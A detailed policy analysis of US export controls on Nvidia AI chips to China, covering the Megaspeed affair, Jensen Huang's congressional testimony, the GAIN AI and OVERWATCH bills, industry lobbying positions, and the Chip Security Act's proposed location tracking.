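Nvidia doesn't need Chinese revenue to fund its research. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, with almost nothing from China. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter, and expects its total operating expenses for the next quarter, including research, to be about $11 billion. In May 2025, Huang valued the whole Chinese AI market at $50 billion a year. Capturing all of it would have added about 11% to Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue. The premise that a chipmaker needs Chinese sales to fund research is more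 persuasive for Huawei, whose chip business is much smaller and would gain far more from each extra sale.

Huang's third premise is the most popular in Washington, and hardly anyone at the hearings disputed it as a general aim. Software written for Nvidia chips is hard to move to other chips, so a country that builds on them tends to keep buying them. But this is mainly a reason to sell to Brazil or Saudi Arabia. A Chinese company's models compete with American ones wherever it offers them, even if it trains them on Nvidia chips. For China, the premise works only if dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage, and Beijing's limits on H200 purchases suggest that it also sees the danger of such dependence.

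### The case against selling

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the opposing view in a July 2026 policy statement: "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." Opponents of such sales argue that China has the engineers, data and electricity to match American AI but lacks chips, so every chip sold eases its worst shortage. A model trained on those chips might help design weapons or break into networks, and a seller cannot limit a chip to harmless work. Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican, told Huang that selling the technology "allows them to compete with us".

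A second argument is that chips for China may come at the expense of buyers elsewhere, because factories and memory makers cannot meet demand. Van Hollen asked why Nvidia had sold to a company in Singapore while American companies were asking for the same chips. Huang replied, correctly, that America does not represent 100% of the world's computing market, but he did not address who should wait. The argument is weaker for the H200, because Nvidia makes its newest chips on a different production process and could not simply switch production from one to the other, but both still compete for scarce memory.

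The case against sales has weaknesses. DeepSeek showed that a capable Chinese developer could do much with restricted hardware, and controls that leak still impose their full cost on Nvidia while withholding less compute from China. The lead they provide is also temporary, so their value depends on how far ahead American companies get before Chinese factories catch up. And Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and buys scarce chips, so it would profit from the policy it recommends. Still, the opponents of sales have the better argument for the next few years, given the evidence about Huawei's output. Huang's argument is stronger for the 2030s, when Huawei could be a serious exporter after years of guaranteed customers.

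Huang's usual compromise is to sell China only older generations of chips, which he described to senators as "far inferior" to what American companies use. The H200 is well behind Nvidia's newest systems, but it was ahead of anything that Huawei, China's alternative to Nvidia, planned to sell in 2026.

### Megaspeed

The 2023 controls also covered foreign buyers with a parent company in China, but a Singapore firm without one could still buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming firm, grew quickly after an executive, Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang), took control in 2023. Van Hollen, citing Bloomberg, said that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. It rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, which was legal. US officials suspect that some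 of the chips also went on to China, which would have been illegal.

Singapore confirmed that it had investigated whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia opened its own inquiry. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, turned up in late November at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no authority has established that it diverted the chips.

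Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Beijing called the allegations smears. Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was an intelligence asset and never gave her confidential information. The relationship matters for policy because Nvidia decided which customers got scarce chips and was largely responsible for checking them. Jensen Huang testified that his business team had managed the account throughout.

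The affair also exposed a dispute inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Trump, asked about this on 16 November, suggested Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China and said he understood both sides. On the same day, BIS issued a rule on remote access to chips in other countries, effective immediately.

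The White House continued to support Huang. Trump said that day that bringing him back "isn't a bad idea", according to Combs's *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (2026). Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, after 11 days, having concluded with input from senior officials that his return posed no security risk. Trump's account was "I convinced them", as quoted in *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026).

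### Does Huang now support tighter controls?

Huang answered questions under oath from the two House committees for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, and from the Senate Banking Committee in public on 3 December. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that he had previously been certain nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. But he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said the smuggling happened further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers.

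He conceded less about Megaspeed. He said Nvidia had compared the chips at Megaspeed's sites with its own shipping records and found no evidence of diversion. But he admitted that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from the press and did not yet know all of them. Counting chips at known sites would not reveal any bought by affiliates Nvidia didn't know about.

Accounts of Jensen Huang's position on new rules differ. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would support efforts by Congress to set limits on chip transfers, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). The House chairmen published the transcript of Huang's interview on 4 December, and the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) presented one excerpt as an admission that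 advanced chip sales need "strong licensing rules". Yet Stanciuc read Huang's House statement as an argument against tighter controls.

These accounts are compatible because Nvidia already sells the H200 under licence, so Huang can praise strong licensing without asking for new restrictions. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate, he promised better compliance, called for cooperation with the government against smuggling and left policy to Washington, but did not ask for tighter controls.

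Huang's answers to senators were more specific. IANS's *Huang says US should keep newest AI chips first, let older compete* (2026) quotes him as saying that America should have the most advanced chips "first and most", while companies sold older ones around the world. Senator Jim Banks asked why Nvidia had reportedly spent $5 million lobbying against his bill to put American buyers first. (That is about what Nvidia spent on all its federal lobbying in 2025.) Huang replied that he didn't know the bill's details. When Senator Bernie Moreno proposed letting the Pentagon decide when a chip was old enough to export, Huang said he would support whatever policy the government set. Pressed for his own opinion, he spoke of trade-offs and unintended consequences.

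Huang now supports stricter enforcement and accepts, at least in principle, that Americans should get the newest chips first, but he still wants to sell older chips to China. Senator Katie Britt asked whether he was advocating such sales and took his answer as a yes. Huang called his position "more nuanced than that".

### What explains the decisions?

Lobbying can explain some of the White House's decisions but not others. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued at the hearing that it had worked, citing $1 million for Trump's inauguration, a $25 million pledge for the White House ballroom and Huang's seat on Air Force One. Huang "sure got what he wanted", she said. She also alleged that Trump and Lutnick's family hold Nvidia stock. Her account fits the July 2025 reversal, which came days after Huang saw Trump, but not the April ban, which came days after the Mar-a-Lago dinner. It also doesn't fit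 the industry's defeats in 2022 and 2023, when chipmakers made much the same arguments to officials who had already decided that Chinese access to compute was a security problem.

The White House may also have influenced Nvidia. Representative Gregory Meeks said after the House interview that, by Huang's account, the administration had solicited the ballroom donation (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*). A government that asks a company for gifts and takes a quarter of the proceeds from its sales is using its own bargaining power. Nvidia's case also differs from those Stigler described, in which industries sought regulation, because Nvidia was paying for an exemption.

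That fits Trump's own preferences, which explain a good deal. He was happy to scrap a Biden rule and liked the government taking a cut. He may also have wanted Huang back because Nvidia has lost more than $2 trillion in market value since its October peak, and few presidents would welcome a longer crisis at a company that size. But these preferences stayed much the same, so they can't explain why Trump banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July.

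Trade bargaining explains those dates better. The ban came as the two countries were raising tariffs on each other, the reversal came with a truce over magnets, and the H200 decision followed the summit with Xi. Trump gave the same reason for Lutnick's alleged delay over Megaspeed. The most likely explanation is that trade talks determined when the White House acted, while Nvidia's access to officials determined what the White House offered and on what terms. Nvidia's general counsel, for example, drafted some of the terms of sale at a Commerce official's request.

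The remote-access rule is the exception. BIS issued it four days after Huang's resignation, on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. That was a surprising time to antagonize China. The scandal explains the timing, although the House had already passed a bill on the same loophole and BIS is unlikely to have written the rule in four days.

Nvidia lost much less at the White House than in Congress. The H200 policy survives, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). During the Senate hearing, Trump posted that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should carry on if it found nothing important (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). But Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, wanted the door to China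 "slammed shut", and the committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

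## Why did cloud providers and AI developers break with chipmakers in Congress?

Chipmakers want to sell to as many countries as they can, while cloud providers and AI developers would rather not wait behind foreign customers for chips. This conflict became public in 2025, when Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed a law to give American buyers priority. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic backed the bill, but it failed. His next bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, offered those buyers less, and only Anthropic openly broke with the rest of the industry over it. Even so, by December 2026 it was much closer to becoming law.

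### How the GAIN AI Act would have worked

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have let American buyers claim chips before a chipmaker could export them to customers in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The buyers would have had 15 days to do so, according to Particle News' *Microsoft and Amazon line up behind GAIN AI Act*. To get an export licence, the chipmaker would then have had to certify that it had met US demand, as Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* explained. For the most powerful chips, BIS would have had to refuse the licence while any American buyer was still waiting. Coinlive's *Amazon Joins Microsoft In Backing Legislation To Restrict Nvidia Chip Exports* puts the threshold for these chips at a total processing performance of 4,800, which would have covered the H200 but not the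 H20.

Supporters presented this as a modest rule, "a measured, technical, and time-sensitive solution" in a phrase from Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). Its effect would depend on whether Americans wanted more chips than Nvidia could make. If they did, some American buyer would always be waiting, and the duty to serve Americans first would effectively ban sales to China for as long as the shortage lasted. Otherwise, Nvidia would face some paperwork and a two-week delay.

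The bill would also have let "trusted" companies move chips to their data centres abroad without applying for a licence each time. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) gave this exemption as a reason for the cloud providers' support. Microsoft had needed such licences for its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and announced in November 2025 that it had permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100 chips there.

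### Why Microsoft and Amazon said yes and Google and Meta said nothing

Microsoft publicly endorsed the bill, and officials at Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that they supported it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in November 2025. Anthropic also backed it. Meta and Google took no position.

Demand for scarce chips doesn't explain Microsoft's and Amazon's support for the bill very well. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200), Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000 and Google 169,000. If demand for Nvidia chips had been the deciding factor, Meta should have publicly supported the bill before Amazon did. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also said on a podcast that same November that his bigger problem was electricity, and that he could end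 up with chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in. A company short of electricity has less use for priority access to chips.

The exemption better explains the companies' positions. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power around the world, so they would have used it constantly. Meta had no cloud business and would have gained little. It also had revenue at stake in China, where advertisers provided about $18 billion in 2024, although nobody has shown that this affected its position.

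Google's position is harder to explain, because it has a large cloud business and could have used the exemption. But it trains its models mainly on its own chips (TPUs), so it depends less on Nvidia than Microsoft does. A law that gave American companies first claim on Nvidia's output would have helped Google's cloud rivals more than Google.

Amazon probably also had a commercial reason to be discreet. Nvidia decides who gets its newest chips first, so it is risky for a customer to campaign publicly against Nvidia's sales. Stocktwits quoted a Futurum Group analyst who said that disputes between Nvidia and the big cloud companies had usually been about products and prices, but were now "getting more complicated".

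### How Nvidia and the White House stopped it

Nvidia answered that it would "never deprive American customers" to serve other countries. If that is true, it is a poor reason to oppose the bill, since a company loses little from a rule against something it never does. Nvidia made a better case when it told lawmakers, according to Particle News, that the bill would distort the market and lead to even tighter limits. A chipmaker that believes it treats American customers fairly may also not want to prove it to BIS each time a buyer complains.

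Trade associations also objected. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Letter re GAIN AI Act* (2025) told congressional leaders of its "serious concerns" on 5 September. Three days later the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents technology companies, called the bill "overly broad" and argued that it would strain BIS, which was already short of staff and money (ITI (2025)). The objection was fair, since BIS would have had to judge whether American companies that claimed to want chips really meant to buy them. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that Congress would do more for the American lead by supporting clean energy for data centres and welcoming foreign engineers. Nadella's complaint about electricity supports that view, although Congress could have taken those steps and passed the bill as well.

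Some officials questioned the need for a law because the Commerce Department could already impose such conditions, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. Trump had not taken a position as of mid-November, but the White House came out against the bill before the year ended.

By then the bill was in the Senate's version of the defence bill for fiscal 2026. MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* reported that a group of former officials and other security experts had urged Congress to keep it there. On 3 December 2025 Huang met Trump and then a group of Republican senators. He told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", but objected to requiring this by law, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*.

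Republican Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana skipped the meeting with Jensen Huang and told reporters that he did not consider Huang an "objective, credible source" on sales to China (Fortune (2025)). That same day, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had left the chip export measure out of the final text. Huang called the decision "wise", according to Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang successfully lobbied* (2025).

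When BIS opened H200 sales to China the next month, it set the condition that American customers should not face shortages, a weaker form of GAIN's central idea. The officials who had said Commerce could do this without a new law were right. But Commerce can relax its own rule whenever the president wants a trade deal, which it could not have done with GAIN.

### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would change

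The OVERWATCH Act was designed to limit that discretion. The version that reached the defence bill would bar chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The administration does not allow those sales now, so the ban would stop the president from approving them later without closing a current market to Nvidia. That option mattered because Trump had floated selling a weakened Blackwell to China in August 2025.

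For other advanced chips, such as the H200, the bill would give Congress 30 days to block a licence. FDD Action (2026) compares this to the process for US foreign military sales, in which the administration notifies Congress of a large arms sale and Congress can stop it with a joint resolution. The president can veto the resolution, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override any of them.

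A review of chip licences on this model would therefore block very little by itself, but it would show Congress licence applications that BIS normally keeps confidential. Nvidia would have to expect hostile senators to learn of a large Chinese order before it shipped, and the Commerce Department would have to defend the order.

Under the bill, a licensed sale could not help an adversary's military or harm American supply or computing capacity, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill. The condition on American supply and capacity is what remains of GAIN. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, called the Senate version a "re-work" of GAIN, but it drops the 15 days that American buyers such as Microsoft and Amazon would have had to claim a shipment first. For these two companies, the bill now mostly adds restrictions. It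 would limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, so cloud providers could lose some customers.

### From a 42–2 vote to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had opposed it, and so had Laura Loomer, a far-right activist with a large following among Trump's supporters. They evidently persuaded few of the committee's Republicans.

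In February, Anthropic's Dario Amodei met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and then spoke privately with Warren. She told reporters afterwards that she and Banks would introduce a Senate version. Axios linked the two events in its headline, *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban*. The meetings may have helped with timing and publicity, but they probably did not create the bill. Warren had been attacking Nvidia's sales to China for months, Banks had already written GAIN, and the House committee had voted a few weeks earlier. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, noted afterwards that Amodei and Huang disagreed about China but both wanted America to lead in AI.

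ITI was often the industry's main public spokesman. Mike Flynn, an ITI senior vice president, appeared before the Banking Committee on 11 June on behalf of 80 companies (Flynn 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). Huang had declined to testify at that hearing. Warren complained in a statement that he had nonetheless found time for a private dinner with Senate Republicans (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on Nvidia CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*).

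In July the bill's supporters got it into the Senate manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes to the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The amendment also included the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking tools, and the Chip Security Act, which covers chip tracking. Conservative groups asked congressional leaders to keep all three in the final text (FAI's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*), but Semafor reported in August that the White House and the tech industry opposed them.

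On 3 September ITI and other business groups asked congressional leaders to drop all three bills. Anthropic then left ITI. An ITI spokesperson told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Anthropic left because of ITI members' "broad consensus position" against the bills. Later that month Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, including OVERWATCH, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The administration was the sensible target because the White House had helped them a year earlier. The defence bill was stuck until after the midterm elections, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), which gave the chipmakers two more months to lobby.

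After the reports about Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, Chris MacKenzie of the pro-regulation group Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would now be "costly for the White House to back Nvidia" in a fight with Congress (quoted in The Straits Times, *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*, 2026). Opponents continued to resist the bills, and in mid-November Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, called for a "clean" defence bill, meaning one without the chip measures (Tiahrt, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

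### Where the bill stands in December 2026

According to Faisal, House and Senate leaders had already accepted the three bills, so Tim Scott's endorsement on 3 December was the last approval they needed to join the defence package. Neither chamber has yet passed the final text, and provisions could still be removed from the package.

The White House has become less outspoken about the bills. It opposed them in August. In September a spokesman, Kush Desai, defended the administration's record by claiming it had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". In November it declined to comment on the bills. Administration officials also differ on export controls more broadly. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to the American lead, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the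 US* (2026).

Nvidia's immediate loss would be small. Faisal puts its sales of less advanced chips in China at $2.4 billion last quarter, about 2% of its revenue, and the Blackwell ban would not affect those sales. Nvidia also announced, during the 11 days between Huang's resignation and his return, that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China. But it would lose the chance that a future trade deal opens China to its best products.

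GAIN and OVERWATCH had the same Senate sponsor, took the same legislative route and faced the same main opponents. GAIN failed even though two of the world's largest companies backed it, while OVERWATCH got further without the support of either. Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists would have predicted the opposite, because the bill that offered more to business should have been easier to pass.

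Two other differences probably mattered more. The House committee had voted for the bill, whereas GAIN came to the final negotiations as a Senate proposal that House leaders could drop without offending one of their own committees. The scandal also made it embarrassing to do Nvidia a favour. It is hard to say how much each contributed. The bill reached the Senate package four months before the scandal, but GAIN had got just as far in the Senate before Nvidia defeated it at the next stage.

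### Public positions and private ones

The table separates what companies have endorsed or opposed openly from what the press has reported about their private lobbying.

| Company | GAIN (2025) | OVERWATCH (2026) | Reported private lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Supported | Member of ITI, which opposes | – |
| Amazon | No public endorsement | Member of ITI, which opposes | Told Senate staff it supported GAIN |
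| Anthropic | Supported | Supports; left ITI over the bills | Amodei met senators in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Not among the known backers | Member of ITI, which opposes | – |
| Google | No position | Member of ITI, which opposes | – |
| Meta | No position | Member of ITI, which opposes | – |
| AMD | Opposed through the chip association | Member of ITI, which opposes | Lobbied the White House with Nvidia |

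ITI membership is weak evidence of what a company wants. ITI also campaigned against GAIN in 2025, although its member Microsoft supported the bill. A "consensus" in a trade association may mean only that no member objected strongly enough to leave. But a member that stays quiet still lends its name to the letter, and Anthropic showed that a company could refuse to do so.

### Interest or principle?

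All these companies justify their positions by appealing to American security or leadership, and so does Nvidia. To tell whether a company is acting on principle or self-interest, one has to find a case where the two conflict and see which it follows.

AMD's position is the easiest to explain. It sells AI chips to China under the same rules as Nvidia, so its commercial interest is enough to account for its position. It has also been much less visible than Nvidia, perhaps because it can free-ride, in Olson's sense, by letting Nvidia bear most of the cost of a campaign that would benefit both. AMD's argument about American leadership would deserve more credit if the company also opposed a rule that restricted only Nvidia's chips.

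Commercial interest again explains most of Microsoft's behavior. It supported the bill that would have simplified its exports and has been far less prominent on the other bill, which has no such benefit. A bill with strict limits on China and no exemption for trusted companies would be a fairer test of whether Microsoft would support controls against its commercial interest. Microsoft did accept the security standards in Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, so it is willing to bear some costs for security, at least when smaller competitors would have more trouble meeting them.

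Amazon designs its own AI chips, called Trainium, but still buys Nvidia's for its customers. It told Senate staff privately that it supported GAIN, which is better evidence of interest than a press release because private support earns a company no public credit. If Trainium replaces most of its Nvidia purchases, Amazon should lose interest in any right to buy first, and continued support for one would suggest another motive.

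Google's silence on GAIN fits its mixed commercial interests. In March 2025 it told the White House that Biden's export rules placed a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies, a complaint about cost rather than a view on China. As Google sells more TPUs to outside customers, it will look more like a chipmaker, and if commercial interests explain its lobbying, it should begin to lobby like one.

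Meta has revealed very little about its position on controls. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all published their proposals when the White House asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, but Meta did not. Meta buys huge numbers of chips and competes with Chinese models, which should give it reasons to support controls, but it also earns a good deal from Chinese advertisers. If it took a side after losing that advertising revenue, this would suggest that the revenue had kept it quiet.

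OpenAI and Anthropic are the most useful companies to compare because their businesses are so similar. Both need enormous amounts of compute, and both lose customers when Chinese developers offer good models cheaply. Of the two, only Anthropic campaigns for export controls, so these interests alone don't explain why it does.

OpenAI's commercial ties to chipmakers did give it a reason to keep quiet. In September 2025 Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in the company, and a few weeks later AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire about a tenth of its shares. But Anthropic had a similar reason. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and less than three months later Amodei was in Washington arguing against Nvidia's sales. Anthropic also does much of its computing on Google's and Amazon's chips, so it would have gained less than most companies from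 first claim on Nvidia's.

Anthropic also gave up revenue in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership. An executive put the loss in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The positions Amodei took to Congress included higher taxes on very rich AI executives, which seems to run against his own financial interest. Anthropic may also have a commercial motive. Keeping chips from Chinese developers would hold back some of its strongest competitors, and a reputation for caution helps it recruit staff and win government work. Still, principle explains more of Anthropic's conduct than of any other company's here. The hardest test of Anthropic's principles would be a compute rule that slowed it down as much as its Chinese rivals, since export controls restrict only the rivals.

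## Who supports and who opposes tracking where AI chips go?

The defence package also contains the Chip Security Act, which deals with chips that are legally exported from the United States to a country such as Malaysia but end up in China. Exporters would have to check that their chips were still where they were supposed to be. China hawks, AI safety groups and firms that sell tracking technology support the bill, while the chip industry's trade associations oppose it. Nvidia resisted endorsing it, but then built software that does much of what the bill would require.

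### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced their version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). In June 2026, its House sponsor, Huizenga, offered a revised text for the defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) covers advanced data-centre chips only while they are outside the United States.

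The Commerce Department would have 210 days from enactment to tell Congress which checks it planned to use, 270 days to publish draft rules, and a year to finish and apply them. The checks could be audits at the customer's site, signed statements from an American company that keeps control of the chips, location checks over a network, or anything else the department found convincing. Requirements could vary by country and company. For example, Microsoft might only have to sign a statement about a data centre in Norway, while a little-known reseller in Malaysia might have to allow an audit.

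The text also mentions kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area, but it does not require either. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Under the actual wording, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" the Commerce Department to require such features, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. The bill therefore does not clearly stop a future administration from demanding a kill switch as a condition of an export licence.

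The Chip Security Act has become milder since 2025. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post calling for faster deadlines, Rehman (2026) compared the original bill with the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Huizenga's June text made it milder still.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring checks | 180 days | One year | One year |
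| Duty to report suspected diversion or tampering | Yes, within 180 days | Yes, within one year | Left to Commerce |
| First review of stronger checks | One year | Two years | Two years |
| If Commerce finds stronger checks appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

In March, the duty to secure chips applied "to the maximum extent practicable", but by June it was limited to what Commerce itself recommended to Congress. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it concluded that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, conflicted with national security, and left a problem with untracked foreign chips that its other powers had failed to solve.

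Rehman assumed that industry pressure had lengthened the deadlines. Huizenga came close to confirming that industry influenced the text when he credited "industry feedback" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

### How a chip can show where it is

The network check relies on the fact that no signal can outrun light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method, which researchers have demonstrated on Nvidia's H100. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key built into the processor, which proves that the answer came from that chip and not another. The server times the exchange. Because the signal has to travel both ways, the chip can be no farther away than half the distance light covers in that time.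 For a reply within 10 milliseconds:

$$d \le \frac{300{,}000\ \text{km/s} \times 0.010\ \text{s}}{2} = 1{,}500\ \text{km}$$

The chip will usually be much closer than this, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre and the equipment along the route adds delay. For a server in Singapore, 1,500 km is precise enough. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so a chip there could not reply within 10 milliseconds. Hanoi is harder because it is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so the reply would have to arrive in under a millisecond to rule out China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method is precise to about 50 miles (80 km). That implies a round trip of about half a millisecond, which is realistic only with a landmark server close to the data centre.

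Dorsey (2026), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, explained that interference with the signal can slow a reply but not speed it up. Interference would therefore make a chip look farther away than it is, which is itself suspicious.

A quick reply shows that a particular chip is within a certain distance of the server. It does not show who is using the chip, so it would not reveal a Chinese company renting it from abroad. A slow reply shows even less, since the network may be congested, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot reply at all. A failed check is best treated as a reason to send an inspector, which would still help BIS because it has far too few people to visit every site.

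### The campaign for and against

When the bill appeared, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was still denying that chips were being smuggled, saying on a trip to Taiwan that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." A Financial Times investigation then found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months, according to Transformer. Supporters of the bill often cite an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, and they argue for tracking partly because nobody knows the real number.

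In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the technology lobby TechNet and other trade bodies wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calling the bill's tracking "burdensome". They wanted a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before Congress legislated. The White House was more receptive, and its AI Action Plan, published the same month, called on the government to explore location verification.

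Nvidia's best-known statement, made in August, was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." (A backdoor is a hidden way into a system.) Beijing had just questioned the company about the security of its H20 chip, so the statement was probably meant for Chinese customers as much as for Congress. Nvidia also distinguished hardware backdoors from "software features, controlled by the user", which left it room to offer such features.

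In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, Huizenga (2025) tried to attach the bill to that year's defence bill, but the amendment did not become law. In March 2026 SIA called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". On 26 March the House committee approved the bill 42 to 0. Even the OVERWATCH Act had drawn two votes against it in the same committee. Tracking is easier to support because a member who wants Nvidia to sell more chips abroad can still vote to find out where they go.

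Six tracking companies wrote to support the bill in June, as NBC News reported in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They are bootleggers in Yandle's sense, because a federal mandate could create a market for their products. One of them, GeoComply, had published *The Chip Security Act* (2026) in February, urging Congress to make location verification "a core element" of its strategic controls. GeoComply knows more about the subject than most lobbyists and may be right that the technology works, but it is not a neutral judge of whether Congress should require it.

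Supporters of the Chip Security Act included AI safety campaigners and two groups on the right, the Foundation for American Innovation (*The Chip Security Act*) and FDD Action (*H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren also backed the bill. "Any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged," she said, according to Faisal.

### Do the objections hold up?

Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued against the 2025 version on security grounds, saying that a mechanism that reports on a chip gives attackers something new to exploit, and that the same chips may run hospitals or military systems. O'Grady compared it to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to listen in. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in that access system a year later, and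 only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

The comparison was somewhat persuasive at the time, because the original Senate bill directed officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips, which could have led to a kill switch. It is less persuasive now. Supporters point out that location software does not need to read a customer's data, and that it relies on an identity check Nvidia already offers to cloud companies. The June text does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and it exempts chips in the United States. But any additional software can contain mistakes, and a chipmaker may well install the same software on chips for the United States and chips for export. The text also still directs Commerce to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use", so foreign buyers have some reason to wonder whether further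 controls will follow.

SIA's strongest commercial argument is that these suspicions will drive customers away. It warned that the bill "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". Supporters reply that tracking would help exports, because Washington could safely allow sales to countries where it now fears smuggling. The original bill's opening provisions, reproduced on congress.wiki, made the same point and suggested that tracked chips could be exported in larger shipments with less delay.

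Accepting tracking in exchange for looser controls would be a good bargain for chipmakers if they could rely on it. Under the June text, however, tracking would be mandatory, while Commerce would only have to report any recommendations for looser controls, so chipmakers might get nothing in return. Still, buyers who dislike tracking have few alternatives while Huawei struggles to supply even China. The objection that tracking will drive buyers away would be more serious if Huawei had good chips to spare.

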